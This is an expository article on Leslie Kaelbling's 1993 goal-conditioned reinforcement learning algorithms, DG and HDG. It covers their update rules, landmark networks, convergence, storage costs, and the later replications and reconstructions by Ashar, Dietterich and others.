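# Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 papers on learning to achieve goals and on hierarchical reinforcement learning

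## Learning the distance to every goal: the DG algorithm

In 1993 Leslie Pack Kaelbling, a computer scientist then at Brown University, published two short papers about machines that learn by trial and error to reach a goal that keeps changing. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), published at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, introduced DG ("distance to goal") learning, an algorithm that estimates how many steps it takes to get from any state of the world to any other. *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* (1993), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, added a more efficient two-level version, HDG. Researchers now call this kind of problem goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, and Park, Oberai and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive RL*, describe *Learning to Achieve Goals* as the first work on it.

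Kaelbling's example is a delivery robot that takes orders. Ashar (1994), in a Brown master's thesis also titled *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, gives more detail. The robot starts at the reception desk of a hotel or an office, makes a delivery to a specified place, and gets a reward and then another address. Because the building stays the same between deliveries, what the robot learns about corridors and doors on its way to room 12 should help it find room 30, but the standard learning methods of the time made poor use of this knowledge.

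### Q-learning and a goal that moves

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) define reinforcement learning as the problem of an agent that learns behaviour through trial and error. The agent can distinguish a finite set S of states of the world (called "situations" in the 1993 papers) and has a set A of actions. The results of its actions are partly random. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), which doesn't depend on anything that happened before s. Each action also brings a reward r, which may be zero. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, where a reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

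If the agent knew T and the rewards, it could compute the best policy. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis, does without that knowledge. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step from s to s′ it corrects one entry:

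Q(s, a) := (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new observation moves the old estimate. The maximum in the formula refers to the best next action according to the table, whichever action the agent actually takes. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that the agent can learn about the best way of behaving while behaving differently.

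The agent must sometimes take actions other than the one with the highest value in its table, because Watkins's proof that the table converges to the true values assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Kaelbling uses a Boltzmann distribution, in which the agent picks action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ). It therefore chooses clearly better actions far more often but still tries the others occasionally. A higher temperature τ makes it explore more.

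Kaelbling observes that much work in the field deals with a special case she calls goals of achievement, in which the agent must reach one particular state as soon as possible. Q-learning can treat this as a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Discounting then makes shorter routes worth more.

This works well enough when the goal never changes. When it does change, a Q-table learned for room 12 still steers the robot to room 12. One option is to start again from an empty table for each delivery. Another, which Ashar used when she ran Q-learning on changing goals, is to make the goal part of the state, so that the table has an entry for every combination of place, destination and action. But Q-learning then treats "in the lobby, bound for room 12" and "in the lobby, bound for room 30" as unrelated states. If the robot drives into a wall on the way to room 12, it corrects only the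 entry for room 12, and it has to hit the same wall again to correct the entry for room 30. Also, if all entries start at zero and the only reward comes on arrival, no entry for a given goal changes until the agent has reached that goal once by chance.

### Counting steps

DG learning drops the reward function and names the goal outright. Kaelbling defines DG\*(s, a, g) as the expected number of steps from state s to goal g when the agent starts with action a and follows the best policy from then on:

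DG\*(s, a, g) = 0 if s = g

DG\*(s, a, g) = 1 + Σ over s′ of T(s, a, s′) · min over a′ of DG\*(s′, a′, g) otherwise

In words, the distance by way of action a is one step, plus the average remaining distance from wherever that step ends up. As in Q-learning, the agent does not know T, so it lets its actual steps stand in for the average. After moving from s to s′ it sets

DG(s, a, g) := (1 − α) DG(s, a, g) + α (1 + min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, g))

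and to act, it looks up its current state and goal and prefers the action with the smallest entry. A policy now maps pairs of state and goal to actions.

The DG rule adds 1 for each step where the Q-learning rule adds the reward r, and it takes a minimum instead of a maximum because shorter distances are better. It also has no discount factor. Q-learning needed one here to favor reaching the goal sooner, but counting steps already does that.

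When the world is random, dropping the discount can change which route the agent chooses. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes 1 step half the time and 20 steps the other half, an average of 10.5. DG learning chooses the first because its average is lower. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, the first route is worth 0.9^10, about 0.35, and the second about 0.51, so Q-learning chooses the second. At γ = 0.995 the first route is worth slightly more (0.951 against 0.950). Maximizing discounted reward only approximates minimizing the average number of steps, and the approximation gets better as γ nears 1.

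The scheme depends on the clause DG\*(s, a, g) = 0 for s = g. The update rule as Kaelbling prints it has no exception for that case, so an implementation has to hold those entries at zero. Otherwise every state, including the goal itself, would have to be one step further from the goal than its best neighbour. No finite set of numbers satisfies that, so the estimates would grow without limit.

### One step, every goal

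The transition probability T(s, a, s′) does not depend on the goal, so turning left in the lobby has the same chance of leading to the same corridor whether the robot is heading for room 12 or room 30. A single observed step from s to s′ is therefore a fair sample for every goal, and the agent can run the update for all g in S, whichever one it is pursuing. Kaelbling calls this all-goals updating and writes that the goal is "relevant only for bookkeeping purposes". All-goals updating also relies on DG learning being off-policy, a property it inherits from Q-learning. The agent's next move toward room 12 may be a terrible one for reaching room 30, but the update for room 30 uses the best next move in the table, whatever the agent actually does next.

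A corridor of five states, numbered 1 to 5, is small enough to work through by hand. The actions are left and right, they never fail, all entries start at 0, and α = 1, so each update replaces the old value. The agent steps right from 2 to 3. Every entry for state 3 is still 0, so DG(2, right, g) becomes 1 + 0 = 1 for every goal except 2, whose entry stays at 0. This is already correct for goal 3 but too low for the others. After starting with a step right, the agent needs 2 steps in total to reach goal 4 and 3 to reach goal 5. Goal 1 also takes 3, because the agent has to return to 2 first.

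The agent then walks on to 4, back to 3, back to 2, and right to 3 again. By now it has tried both actions in state 3, and both have entries of 1 for goals 1, 4 and 5. This fifth step therefore raises DG(2, right, g) to 2 for those three goals.

| Goal g | True DG\*(2, right, g) | Estimate after step 1 | Estimate after step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
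| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The distance to goal 4 is now correct, and the distances to goals 1 and 5 are one too low. If the agent had been heading for 5 and had corrected only the entries for 5, the same walk would have left all the other rows at zero.

The estimates in this example approach the true distances from below, so an action the agent has not yet tried, whose estimate is still zero, looks like the shortest way to every goal. This encourages the agent to try it. Earlier analyses had concluded that learning to reach a goal with no prior knowledge takes exponential time in many cases. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simple change in the task representation or in the initial values makes it tractable. Adding to the distance for each step, with estimates that start at zero, is a change of this sort.

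Kaelbling again chooses actions using the Boltzmann distribution, which now favours short distances. Ashar gives the probability of action a as proportional to e^((DGmax − DG(s, a, g))/τ), where DGmax is the largest entry for that state and goal. At τ = 0.1, the temperature in Kaelbling's experiments, an action whose estimated distance is one step shorter than another's is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, so the agent tries different actions mainly where their estimated distances are nearly equal.

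Kaelbling says that the extra work of all-goals updating will not speed up learning or performance on the goal the agent is pursuing. The benefit comes when the next goal arrives, and she reports that DG learning then needs an order of magnitude less data than conventional Q-learning. Most of that advantage probably comes from the shared updates and little from counting steps instead of rewards, since she claims only that DG learning is "somewhat more effective" than Q-learning for a single fixed goal. In principle, Q-values could be updated for all goals too, provided the agent knows what reward it would have received under each one. In DG learning the agent already has this knowledge because the goal is named explicitly.

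The abstract of *Learning to Achieve Goals* mentions a further tool: Kaelbling also applied "traditional relaxation techniques" to the problem. Park and colleagues trace to this paper the use of the triangle inequality in correcting value estimates, that is, the fact that the distance from s to g cannot exceed the distance from s to some third state w plus the distance from w to g. In shortest-path algorithms, relaxation means lowering an estimate whenever a route through a third state turns out to be shorter. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Floyd-Warshall Reinforcement Learning*, give one form of it for a learning agent. They adapt the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest path between every pair of points in a graph by repeating

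D[i, j] ← min { D[i, j], D[i, k] + D[k, j] }

In the corridor, such a rule would add the step from 2 to 3 to the step from 3 to 4 and get the correct distance of 2 for goal 4 after two steps, whereas one-step updates took five. Because the rule only lowers estimates, it cannot correct ones that start at zero, so Dhiman and colleagues start with every state marked as unreachable. Their loop also goes through the whole table after every step.

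### Whether the estimates converge

Kaelbling had no proof that DG values converge to the true distances. She conjectured that they do, under restrictions similar to those for Q-learning, and Ashar repeated the conjecture in May 1994. Tsitsiklis had already completed a proof that covers it in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (1994), whose final manuscript dates from September 1993. That paper never mentions DG learning.

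An earlier proof by Watkins and Dayan, from 1992, covered problems without a discount. According to Tsitsiklis, however, it assumed that every policy eventually leads to a final state where costs stop. Goals of achievement break that assumption. In the corridor, for example, the policy "always go left" never reaches state 5. Tsitsiklis requires only that at least one policy reach the final state with probability 1, and that every policy that fails to do so have an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state.

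To apply this to DG learning, we can take one goal g at a time, treating g as the final state, giving each step taken anywhere else a cost of 1, and setting the discount factor to 1. Kaelbling's update to the entries DG(s, a, g) is then exactly the Q-learning update that Tsitsiklis analyses, written with costs. His first condition holds if the agent can reach g from every state. His second always holds, because an agent that might never reach g incurs a cost of 1 for every step it takes without reaching it. His theorem also requires the estimates to stay bounded, which a lemma in the same paper guarantees when costs are never negative and the table does not start below zero. So the entries for g converge to the true distances with probability 1. The same argument works for each of the finitely many goals, so the whole table converges.

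The convergence proof also requires the learning rate for each entry to shrink, slowly enough that the rates sum to infinity but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. All-goals updating helps with this because each trial counts for every goal. Tsitsiklis allows the agent to choose actions based on what it has learned so far, which he points out the 1992 proof implicitly ruled out. DG learning needs this because its Boltzmann choices depend on the current table.

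The conjecture is therefore true, but the theorem does not cover the fixed learning rate of 0.4 that Kaelbling used. In a random world, a fixed rate keeps the estimates shifting with each lucky or unlucky step, however long the run. Her description also lets the table start at any value, including negative ones, which Tsitsiklis's lemma excludes. Yu and Bertsekas (2013), in *On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, closed that gap by proving that the estimates stay bounded even then. Tsitsiklis left the speed of convergence for further research, but he did remark that Q-learning wastes information by using each observation only once. All-goals updating uses each observation once per goal, so his criticism still applies to any particular goal.

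### What the table costs

To choose an action, the agent compares only |A| entries, one for each action. Learning takes more computation, because for each of |S| goals the agent has to find the smallest of |A| entries at the new state, which makes |S||A| operations per step. The table has |S|²|A| entries. In a world of 100 states and 4 actions, learning takes 400 operations per step and the table has 40,000 entries, whereas Q-learning for one permanent goal needs 400 entries.

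Q-learning with the goal added to the state needs the same 40,000 entries, so the table is this large because it covers every goal, whichever method fills it in. DG learning does more work per step, however. If updating every goal takes too much computation, Kaelbling suggests updating only some of them each time, chosen at random or in rotation. This saves time but doesn't shrink the table, which would hold 400 million entries for a grid of 100 by 100 squares, still a modest floor plan for a delivery robot.

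## Steering by landmarks: the HDG algorithm

A robot crossing a building only needs to know roughly where its destination lies to set off in the right direction. Exact distances start to matter once it gets close. HDG ("hierarchical distance to goal") uses this fact to save memory. The agent keeps DG values only for nearby goals and for a few chosen states called landmarks, and it uses a small table of distances between landmarks to cross the rest of the world. Kaelbling compares this to planning a long drive. The driver works out how to reach the nearest freeway ramp, which freeways to take, and how to get from the exit to the destination, without looking for the best overall path.

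### Dividing the world into regions

HDG uses a landmark network, which Kaelbling defines as a triple (L, NL, N). L is the set of landmarks, which are ordinary states. NL maps each state to its nearest landmark, and N maps each landmark to the neighbouring landmarks the agent can head for next.

To build such a network on a floor plan, Kaelbling first places the landmarks, which can go anywhere. Each state then joins the region of its nearest landmark, which produces a Voronoi diagram. Two landmarks are neighbours if their regions touch. Her example is a 10-by-10 grid with 12 landmarks. Giving each landmark more neighbours would make routes more direct, but the agent would have more options to compare.

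"Nearest" should ideally be measured by the number of steps the agent needs under the best policy, but the agent has not yet learned this. Kaelbling therefore accepts any rough measure that groups together states that are reasonably close to each other. In her version, the designer supplies the network and it stays fixed, though Ashar later had the agent learn the regions.

### Choosing a heading

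Before every step, an agent in state s with goal g does the following:

1. It looks up the two nearest landmarks, NL(s) and NL(g).
2. If they are the same, s and g share a region, and the agent takes the action a with the lowest DG(s, a, g).
3. If they differ, the agent finds the neighbour l of NL(s) with the lowest Γ(NL(s), l, NL(g)) and takes the action a with the lowest DG(s, a, l).

Γ(l1, l2, l3) is the estimated distance from landmark l1 to landmark l3 by the shortest route that goes to l2, a neighbour of l1, first. If D(l1, l2) stands for the smallest DG(l1, a, l2) over all actions a, then

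Γ(l1, l2, l3) = D(l1, l2) + min over l of Γ(l2, l, l3)

where l ranges over the neighbours of l2. A path that Ashar traces through a 10-by-10 grid shows how this works. She numbers the squares from 0 at the top left to 99 at the bottom right, so that the first digit gives the row and the second the column. The agent is at 70, in the region of landmark 50, and its goal is 76, in the region of landmark 77. If moves never fail, it takes 5 steps from landmark 50 to landmark 55 and 4 more to 77, so Γ(50, 55, 77) = 9. Suppose landmark 93 also neighbours both 50 and 77. That route takes 7 + 6 = 13 steps, so the agent heads for 55.

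The agent learns its DG values as before, except that all-goals updating now covers only the other states in its region and the neighbouring landmarks. When a step crosses into another region, the entries that the update needs at the new state may not exist, and Kaelbling doesn't specify what happens then.

Learning the Γ values step by step would be difficult because the agent so rarely stands on a landmark, so Kaelbling instead recomputes the whole table periodically. She sets Γ(l1, l2, l2) to D(l1, l2) for each pair of neighbours, sets the distance from any landmark to itself to zero, and fills in the rest with a modified version of the Floyd-Warshall shortest-path algorithm. The table needs to be recomputed often early in a run, when the DG values change quickly, but can be recomputed less often later.

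### Re-planning at every step

If every action worked as intended, the agent could go to the nearest landmark, follow the network to the one nearest the goal, and then walk to the goal, running each leg to its end as a subroutine. Kaelbling considers this unsafe in a world where actions can have random results. In her analogy, the driver may slide off the freeway at any moment. HDG therefore uses landmarks only as points to aim for, and the agent repeats its choice after every step, from wherever it is. Once it enters a new region, it aims for the next landmark, even if it never reached the previous one. Kaelbling finds this closer to sailing or flying than to driving on freeways.

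In Ashar's example, the agent moves up from 70 to 60 and then right. At 63 it enters the region of landmark 55 and immediately starts aiming for 77. A path through 60 and 63 takes at least 8 steps. Stopping at landmarks 50, 55 and 77 on the way would take 12, while the shortest path, straight along the row, takes 6.

Ashar adds that if the agent's first move misfires and it lands on 80 instead of 60, it copes easily: it would start aiming for landmark 93. By Kaelbling's rule, this change of landmark can happen only if 80 and 70 lie in different regions, because the agent chooses its landmark based on its region alone. It chooses each action based on its exact state, so even after a slip within a region it decides again which way to move.

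*Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, also appeared in 1993 and uses a different kind of hierarchy. It divides a maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, with a "manager" for each area. A manager can tell the manager below it to get the agent to the next area north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the present area. It rewards the lower manager for obeying even when the command was a mistake, so the lower levels can become competent before the upper ones have learned where the goal is. After giving a command, a manager regains control only when the agent enters a different area at that manager's level of detail.

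Kaelbling grants that this works very well in Dayan and Hinton's test maze, where moves never fail. She objects that in a random world, handing over control can leave the agent carrying out an entirely inappropriate low-level behaviour. The two methods are more alike on this point than she suggests, because a feudal manager regains control whenever the agent changes area, even by accident, and an HDG agent also keeps the same landmark until it changes region.

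Random moves probably harm the feudal managers' learning more than HDG's. Ashar points out that a manager may do as it was told and still, through bad luck, get a result that contradicts the order. Dayan and Hinton update a manager's values only if the agent ended up where the lower levels were ordered to take it, so frequent accidental moves would waste much of the experience. HDG has no such condition. It can learn its DG values from accidental moves as well as intended ones, and it derives its Γ values from the DG values.

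Feudal learning is more general than HDG because it accepts any reward function, while HDG handles only goals of achievement. But the feudal system has to discover where the goal is, whereas an HDG agent receives each new goal as an input. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the feudal system slowly learned to stop searching the old place before it could explore efficiently for the new one.

Kaelbling also discusses two other hierarchical learners. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Abstract Models*, Singh (1992) had an agent learn models of its environment at several levels of detail and practise on them in simulation. Kaelbling's agents don't do this. In a 1993 thesis at Carnegie Mellon, Long-Ji Lin had a robot learn elementary skills first and then how to combine them. Lin assumed that actions always have their intended effect and that the experimenter can instantly move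 the robot elsewhere.

### What the landmarks save

For each state and action, an HDG table has one entry for every state in the same region and one for every neighbouring landmark, instead of one for every state in the world. If |P| is the size of a region and |D| the number of neighbours a landmark has, storage grows in proportion to

|S||A|(|P| + |D|) + |D||L|²

where the last term is for the Γ values. With 100 states, 4 actions, 12 landmarks and 5 neighbours each, this comes to about 6,000 numbers, against 40,000 for DG learning. The calculation is only an illustration, since it assumes regions of equal size and the same number of neighbours everywhere. However, Thomas Dietterich (1999), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, counted the entries for Kaelbling's actual grid and arrived at nearly the same total.

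| What HDG stores | Illustration | Dietterich's count |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to states in the same region | 100 × 4 × 100/12 ≈ 3,333 | 3,536 |
| Distances to landmarks | 100 × 4 × 5 = 2,000 | 2,028 |
| Γ values | 5 × 12² = 720 | 506 |
| Total | about 6,053 | 6,070 |

His first figure is higher because some regions are larger than others, and his Γ count is lower because most landmarks have fewer than five neighbours. His middle row also includes the distance from each state to its own region's landmark, which Kaelbling's rule doesn't need as a separate entry.

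Each step also takes less computation. All-goals updating takes |A|(|P| + |D|) operations, about 53 in the illustration, compared with 400 for DG learning. Recomputing the Γ values takes on the order of |D||L|³ operations, or 8,640 here, so doing it at every step would add far more computation than the landmarks save. Kaelbling did it once every 1,000 steps, which adds about 9 operations per step on average.

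More landmarks mean smaller regions, fewer DG values and better paths, but the Γ table grows with the square of their number and the work of recomputing it grows with the cube. With |D| held to a small constant, Kaelbling calculates that storage is lowest when |L| is about |S|^(2/3)|A|^(1/3), and then grows no faster than |S|^(4/3)|A|. If the agent recomputes Γ at constant intervals, time is lowest when |L| is about |S|^(1/4)|A|^(1/4), and then grows no faster than |S|^(3/4)|A|. For the 100-state grid, these formulas give about 34 landmarks for storage and 4 or 5 for time, but they ignore constant factors, which matter in a world this small. With five neighbours per landmark, the storage formula given earlier reaches its minimum at about 16 landmarks.

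The reduction is much larger on the 100 by 100 grid. DG learning needs 400 million entries there, while HDG, with about 340 landmarks and five neighbours each, would need about 2 million. But each recomputation of Γ would take around 200 million operations. For such cases Kaelbling proposes a further level of hierarchy, in which a second set of landmarks divides the first into groups and the agent keeps Γ values only within each group.

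### Why some paths are too long

In exchange for these savings, the agent sometimes takes a detour. In Ashar's example, moving up or right from 70 brings the agent equally close to landmark 55, but only moving right brings it closer to the goal. The agent's tables don't include the distance from 70 to the goal, so it cannot tell which move is better.

Kaelbling maps all the squares where HDG's choice differs from the best one when the goal is in the middle of the bottom row. Some are in the upper left corner. The shortest route through the network from there includes a landmark halfway down the left edge, so the agent moves left instead of straight toward the goal. Another is the square directly above the goal. It belongs to a different region, so the agent aims for the landmark of the goal's region even though the goal is one step away. Kaelbling notes that this goal produces more such errors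 than others do, and that this may be an artifact of such a simple world.

Kaelbling gives no limit on how long the detours can get, but suggests that work on approximate shortest paths might show that, in certain kinds of worlds, the agent's path stays within a constant factor of the shortest length. Ashar followed this up with an algorithm by Philip Klein and Sairam Subramanian for planar graphs, which are networks that can be drawn on a flat surface without links crossing. Ashar argues that using it to help place landmarks would keep paths within a factor of 1 + ε of the shortest, for a chosen ε between 0 and 1, even if the agent walked rigidly from landmark to landmark. However, the method requires the true distances in advance, and Ashar did not implement it.

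### Dietterich's reconstruction

Dietterich rebuilt HDG in MAXQ, his framework for hierarchical learning. MAXQ divides a task into subtasks that call one another like subroutines, and it splits the value of a task into the value of the current subtask and the cost of finishing the task afterwards. In HDG, this gives three costs for an agent outside the goal's region: from its state to a landmark, from that landmark to the landmark of the goal's region, and from there to the goal. In his description, the agent adds these up for its own landmark and each neighbouring one, then heads for the landmark with the lowest total.

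This differs from Kaelbling's rule, which measures the first leg from the landmark of the agent's region, so her agent heads for the same landmark from everywhere in a region. Dietterich's version can choose different landmarks for different squares. He also describes the routes between landmarks as subroutines that the agent runs one after another. HDG does calculate distances this way, since a Γ value is the length of a trip through every landmark on the route, but the agent usually bypasses the landmarks, as Dietterich notes. He adds that these shortcuts make up for HDG's overestimates of the distance.

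His MAXQ framework also shows that HDG makes some approximations. By storing a single distance for each leg between landmarks, HDG in effect assumes that the agent always reaches the landmark it aims for. It also ignores the chance that the agent slips out of the goal's region just before arriving. For a random version of the grid, MAXQ needs 12,361 values without these assumptions and 6,171 with them. Part of HDG's saving therefore depends on treating a random world as if moves never failed, although even the larger figure is less than a third of what DG learning stores.

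Dietterich considers the interruption of subtasks one of HDG's most important contributions. It directly inspired a procedure in MAXQ that chooses again at every level after each step. He proves that, given the exact values of a hierarchical policy, an agent that chooses this way performs at least as well as one that finishes each subtask. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, prove a similar result for a broad class of subroutines and remark that Kaelbling may have been the first to show the effect in experiments. Dietterich's theorem does not cover HDG as Kaelbling wrote it, because her agent chooses landmarks by their distance from another landmark, not from its own state.

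Dietterich then tested his MAXQ version on Kaelbling's grid, averaging over 100 runs. It learned about three times as fast as ordinary Q-learning when each subtask ignored information irrelevant to it, but much more slowly than Q-learning otherwise. At first the agent could take up to 3,000 steps before choosing a subtask again, and Dietterich lowered this limit by two after each trial until the agent was choosing at every step. Choosing more often shortened the average path by about one step, though Q-learning eventually found paths about one step shorter still. Moves never failed in this experiment, so the improvement came entirely from shortcuts past the landmarks. The experiment therefore did not test recovery from failed moves, which was Kaelbling's original reason for re-planning.

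## The experiments of 1993 and the replication of 1994

HDG chooses again after every step because moves can go wrong, and most do in the 10-by-10 grid with 12 landmarks where Kaelbling tested it. The agent can try to move north, south, east or west, but it has only a 0.2 chance of landing on the square it aims for, and the same chance of landing on each of the four squares next to that one. An agent that tries to go north therefore has a 0.2 chance of moving one square north, 0.2 of moving two, 0.2 of staying where it is, and 0.4 of ending up one square to the northeast or northwest. If it tries to leave the grid, it stays put. Kaelbling picked this pattern of errors arbitrarily, and says that informal tests with other patterns gave similar results.

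The errors slow the agent only a little while it crosses the grid, since its average movement is still one square in the direction it chose. They matter more near the goal, because away from the edges no move gives the agent more than a 0.2 chance of landing on it. When the agent reaches the goal, a new one appears on a random square. The score is the number of goals reached divided by the number of steps taken. In tests by Ashar, an agent with an optimal policy scored about 0.104, or one goal every 9.6 steps. If moves never failed, the average trip would take fewer than 7 steps.

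### Kaelbling's results

*Learning to Achieve Goals* reports that DG learning beat Q-learning in a random world of this kind. Kaelbling writes that DG learning needed about a tenth of the data when the goal kept changing.

Kaelbling compared HDG with DG learning by running each algorithm 10 times for 20,000 steps. Both worked best with a learning rate of 0.4 and a temperature of 0.1. HDG reached more goals early in the run, but DG learning ended at a higher level. Kaelbling gives two possible reasons. The landmarks sometimes lead the agent along a longer path, and an HDG agent experiments twice at every step, when it chooses a landmark and when it chooses a move. The extra experimenting slows the agent down once it knows the world well. HDG ran more than three times as fast as DG learning, though Kaelbling describes both programs as naive implementations. When she replaced her landmark network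 with randomly generated ones, the results did not vary widely.

She presents the comparison as a graph and gives no average scores. The vertical axis goes up to 0.8 goals per step, almost eight times what Ashar's optimal agent achieved, so the labels are probably too high by a factor of ten. The graph can show which algorithm was ahead at each stage, but not reliably by how much.

### DG learning against Q-learning

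Ashar repeated both comparisons for her 1994 thesis and gives scores. Kaelbling approved the thesis, so this was not an independent check, but several of its results conflicted with hers. Ashar first compared DG learning with Q-learning on the 10-by-10 grid, moving the agent to a random square after each success. The scores are in goals per step, averaged over 10 runs.

| Test | DG learning | Q-learning | Optimal agent |
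|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.0718 | 0.0748 | 0.1052 |
| Changing goals | 0.0733 | 0.0053 | 0.1042 |

With one fixed goal, Ashar found no significant difference between the two methods, whereas Kaelbling had called DG learning "somewhat more effective". The runs varied enough that Ashar's test could have missed an advantage of up to about 10%, so the findings may be compatible, but any advantage is small.

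With changing goals, DG learning scored about 14 times as high as Q-learning, and it did as well with 100 possible goals as it had with one. Q-learning reached a goal only once every 187 steps. An agent moving at random would need about 200, so Q-learning had learned almost nothing useful. This is less surprising given that each step corrects only one of the 40,000 entries in its table, and most of Ashar's runs on this grid lasted only 30,000 steps.

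With a single goal, only counting steps could have helped DG learning, and it made no measurable improvement. Nearly all the gain with changing goals therefore seems to come from all-goals updating.

This argument is still indirect, because Ashar did not give Q-learning the same updating. With that change, Q-learning would probably have come close to DG learning. She also kept the settings from the fixed-goal test for both methods, and Q-learning might have done somewhat better with settings chosen for the harder task.

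### DG learning against HDG

Ashar's second comparison included two larger grids and two versions of HDG. One version periodically recomputes the whole table of distances between landmarks (the Γ values), as Kaelbling's did, and the other corrects a few values at a time.

| Grid | Runs | DG learning | HDG, recomputed Γ | HDG, incremental Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 10 of 30,000 steps | 0.0805 | 0.0612 | 0.0605 |
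| 20 by 20 | 10 of 30,000 steps | 0.0189 | 0.0253 | 0.0245 |
| 30 by 30 | 1 of 100,000 steps | 0.0076 | not tested | 0.0192 |

On the 10-by-10 grid, Ashar found DG learning ahead throughout, whereas Kaelbling had found HDG ahead early on. Ashar used 10 landmarks instead of 12 and placed them at random for each run, ran the algorithms for 30,000 steps instead of 20,000, and plotted averages over 500 steps instead of 200. Her learning rates also started higher, at 0.75 for DG learning and 0.6 for HDG, and fell to 0.4, the rate Kaelbling used.

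Ashar doesn't say which of these differences was responsible. The placement of the landmarks is an unlikely cause, since Kaelbling's random networks made little difference. The learning rates are a more likely one, because estimates that start at zero reach the true distances sooner when the rate is high, and DG learning got the larger increase. The coarser averages may also have hidden a very short lead.

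On the two larger grids, HDG led at first and DG learning caught up later. This fits Kaelbling's expectation that HDG's early advantage would grow with the size of the world, although she had several levels of landmarks in mind and Ashar used one. However, the scores depend heavily on when the run ends, because they average over all steps, so an early lead raises them, and the curves were still changing when Ashar stopped. The result for the 30-by-30 grid also comes from a single run.

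The 20-by-20 figures also appear to contain a copying error. The standard deviations that Ashar prints for DG learning and for HDG with recomputed Γ values (0.001542023 and 0.001824654) are identical to those for the 10-by-10 grid. She reports that HDG's lead over DG learning was statistically significant, which is probably still true, because the real standard deviations would have to be about four times the printed ones to overturn it. But the printed figures do not support her claim that recomputing the Γ values worked significantly better than correcting them incrementally.

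Some of HDG's shortfall on the small grid must come from its detours. Hengst's results in *Variable Resolution Hierarchical RL* give an idea of how much ignoring detail hurts performance, though they are not comparable with Ashar's scores because Hengst used Kaelbling's grid with moves that never fail. His algorithm, HEXQ, divides a problem into regions and learns how to leave each one.

With full detail, HEXQ found the shortest paths, which averaged 6.6 steps. In one test the agent ignored the goal's position within a neighbouring region until it reached that region. Hengst compares the effect to Kaelbling's idea of aiming for the next region's landmark. The average path grew by 6% to 7.0 steps, while the number of stored values fell to 5,108, about 13% of what ordinary Q-learning needs. The average was 7.5 steps when the agent chose its route by region alone, also ignoring its own position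 within its region.

On Ashar's 10-by-10 grid, the HDG agent needed about 16.4 steps per goal, 32% more than the DG agent's 12.4. That difference is much larger than Hengst's 6% or 14%. The comparison is rough, because detours may add more steps when moves fail and Ashar's averages include the time spent learning. But it suggests that detours were not the only cause, so the extra experimenting, Kaelbling's other explanation, may also have contributed.

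### Running time

In Ashar's tests, HDG with recomputed Γ values took about a third more computing time than DG learning on the 10-by-10 grid and more than twice as much on the 20-by-20 grid, whereas Kaelbling's HDG had been over three times as fast as DG learning. Most of the discrepancy probably arose because Ashar recomputed the table every 100 steps and Kaelbling every 1,000. Ashar also used 20 landmarks on the larger grid, which made each recomputation take much longer.

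Her incremental version avoids this cost. Whenever the agent crosses from the region of landmark l1 into the region of landmark l2, it makes the following correction for every landmark l3:

Γ(l1, l2, l3) := (1 − α₂) Γ(l1, l2, l3) + α₂ (D(l1, l2) + min over l of Γ(l2, l, l3))

Here α₂ is a separate learning rate for the Γ values. The update applies all-goals updating to landmarks, using border crossings instead of single steps, because the agent crosses borders much more often than it stands on a landmark. With 10 landmarks and five neighbours each, one correction takes around 50 operations, compared with 5,000 for recomputing the table. The incremental version took about half as long as DG learning on the 10-by-10 grid and less than a quarter as long on the 20-by-20 grid, with almost no loss in score.

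### Exploration, learned regions and more levels

Ashar also changed how the agent explores. She had noticed that after a few unlucky results, an agent using the Boltzmann distribution might hardly ever try a good action again. At the low temperature she used, the agent almost never chooses an action that looks even one step worse than another, and it can't correct a wrong estimate of an action without trying it.

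In her alternative, the agent usually takes the action with the lowest value of

DG(s, a, g) − c / (number of times it has tried a in s)

and otherwise moves at random. The constant c sets how strongly the agent favours actions it has rarely tried. Random moves made up 5% of the total at first and 0.5% later. On the 10-by-10 grid this raised DG learning's score from 0.0801 to 0.1042.

That equals the optimal agent's score in the earlier test, which is suspiciously good. Ashar's average covers the whole run, including an early period when the new rule did worse than the old one, so a learning agent should have scored lower. Perhaps the two tests differed in a way she does not mention. Still, the improvement is large enough to suggest that much of DG learning's shortfall in the other experiments came from poor exploration. The rule did not help HDG, whose score fell from 0.0626 to 0.0573, and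 in informal tests on a 20-by-20 grid it made no significant difference to DG learning either.

Another of Ashar's extensions removes the need for a designer to draw the regions, and Kaelbling and colleagues cite her thesis for this in their survey. The landmarks stay fixed, but at regular intervals the algorithm compares each state's current landmark with that landmark's neighbours and assigns the state to whichever now seems closest. Two landmarks are neighbours if the agent has crossed directly from one's region to the other's.

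She tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with walls. When the agent started with regions that would have been correct without the walls, it scored 0.0563, and the regions settled after about 20,000 steps. When it started with states assigned to landmarks at random, it scored 0.0299, and the regions were still changing at the end of the run. The method can therefore improve a rough map, but Ashar's results give little reason to think it can work without one.

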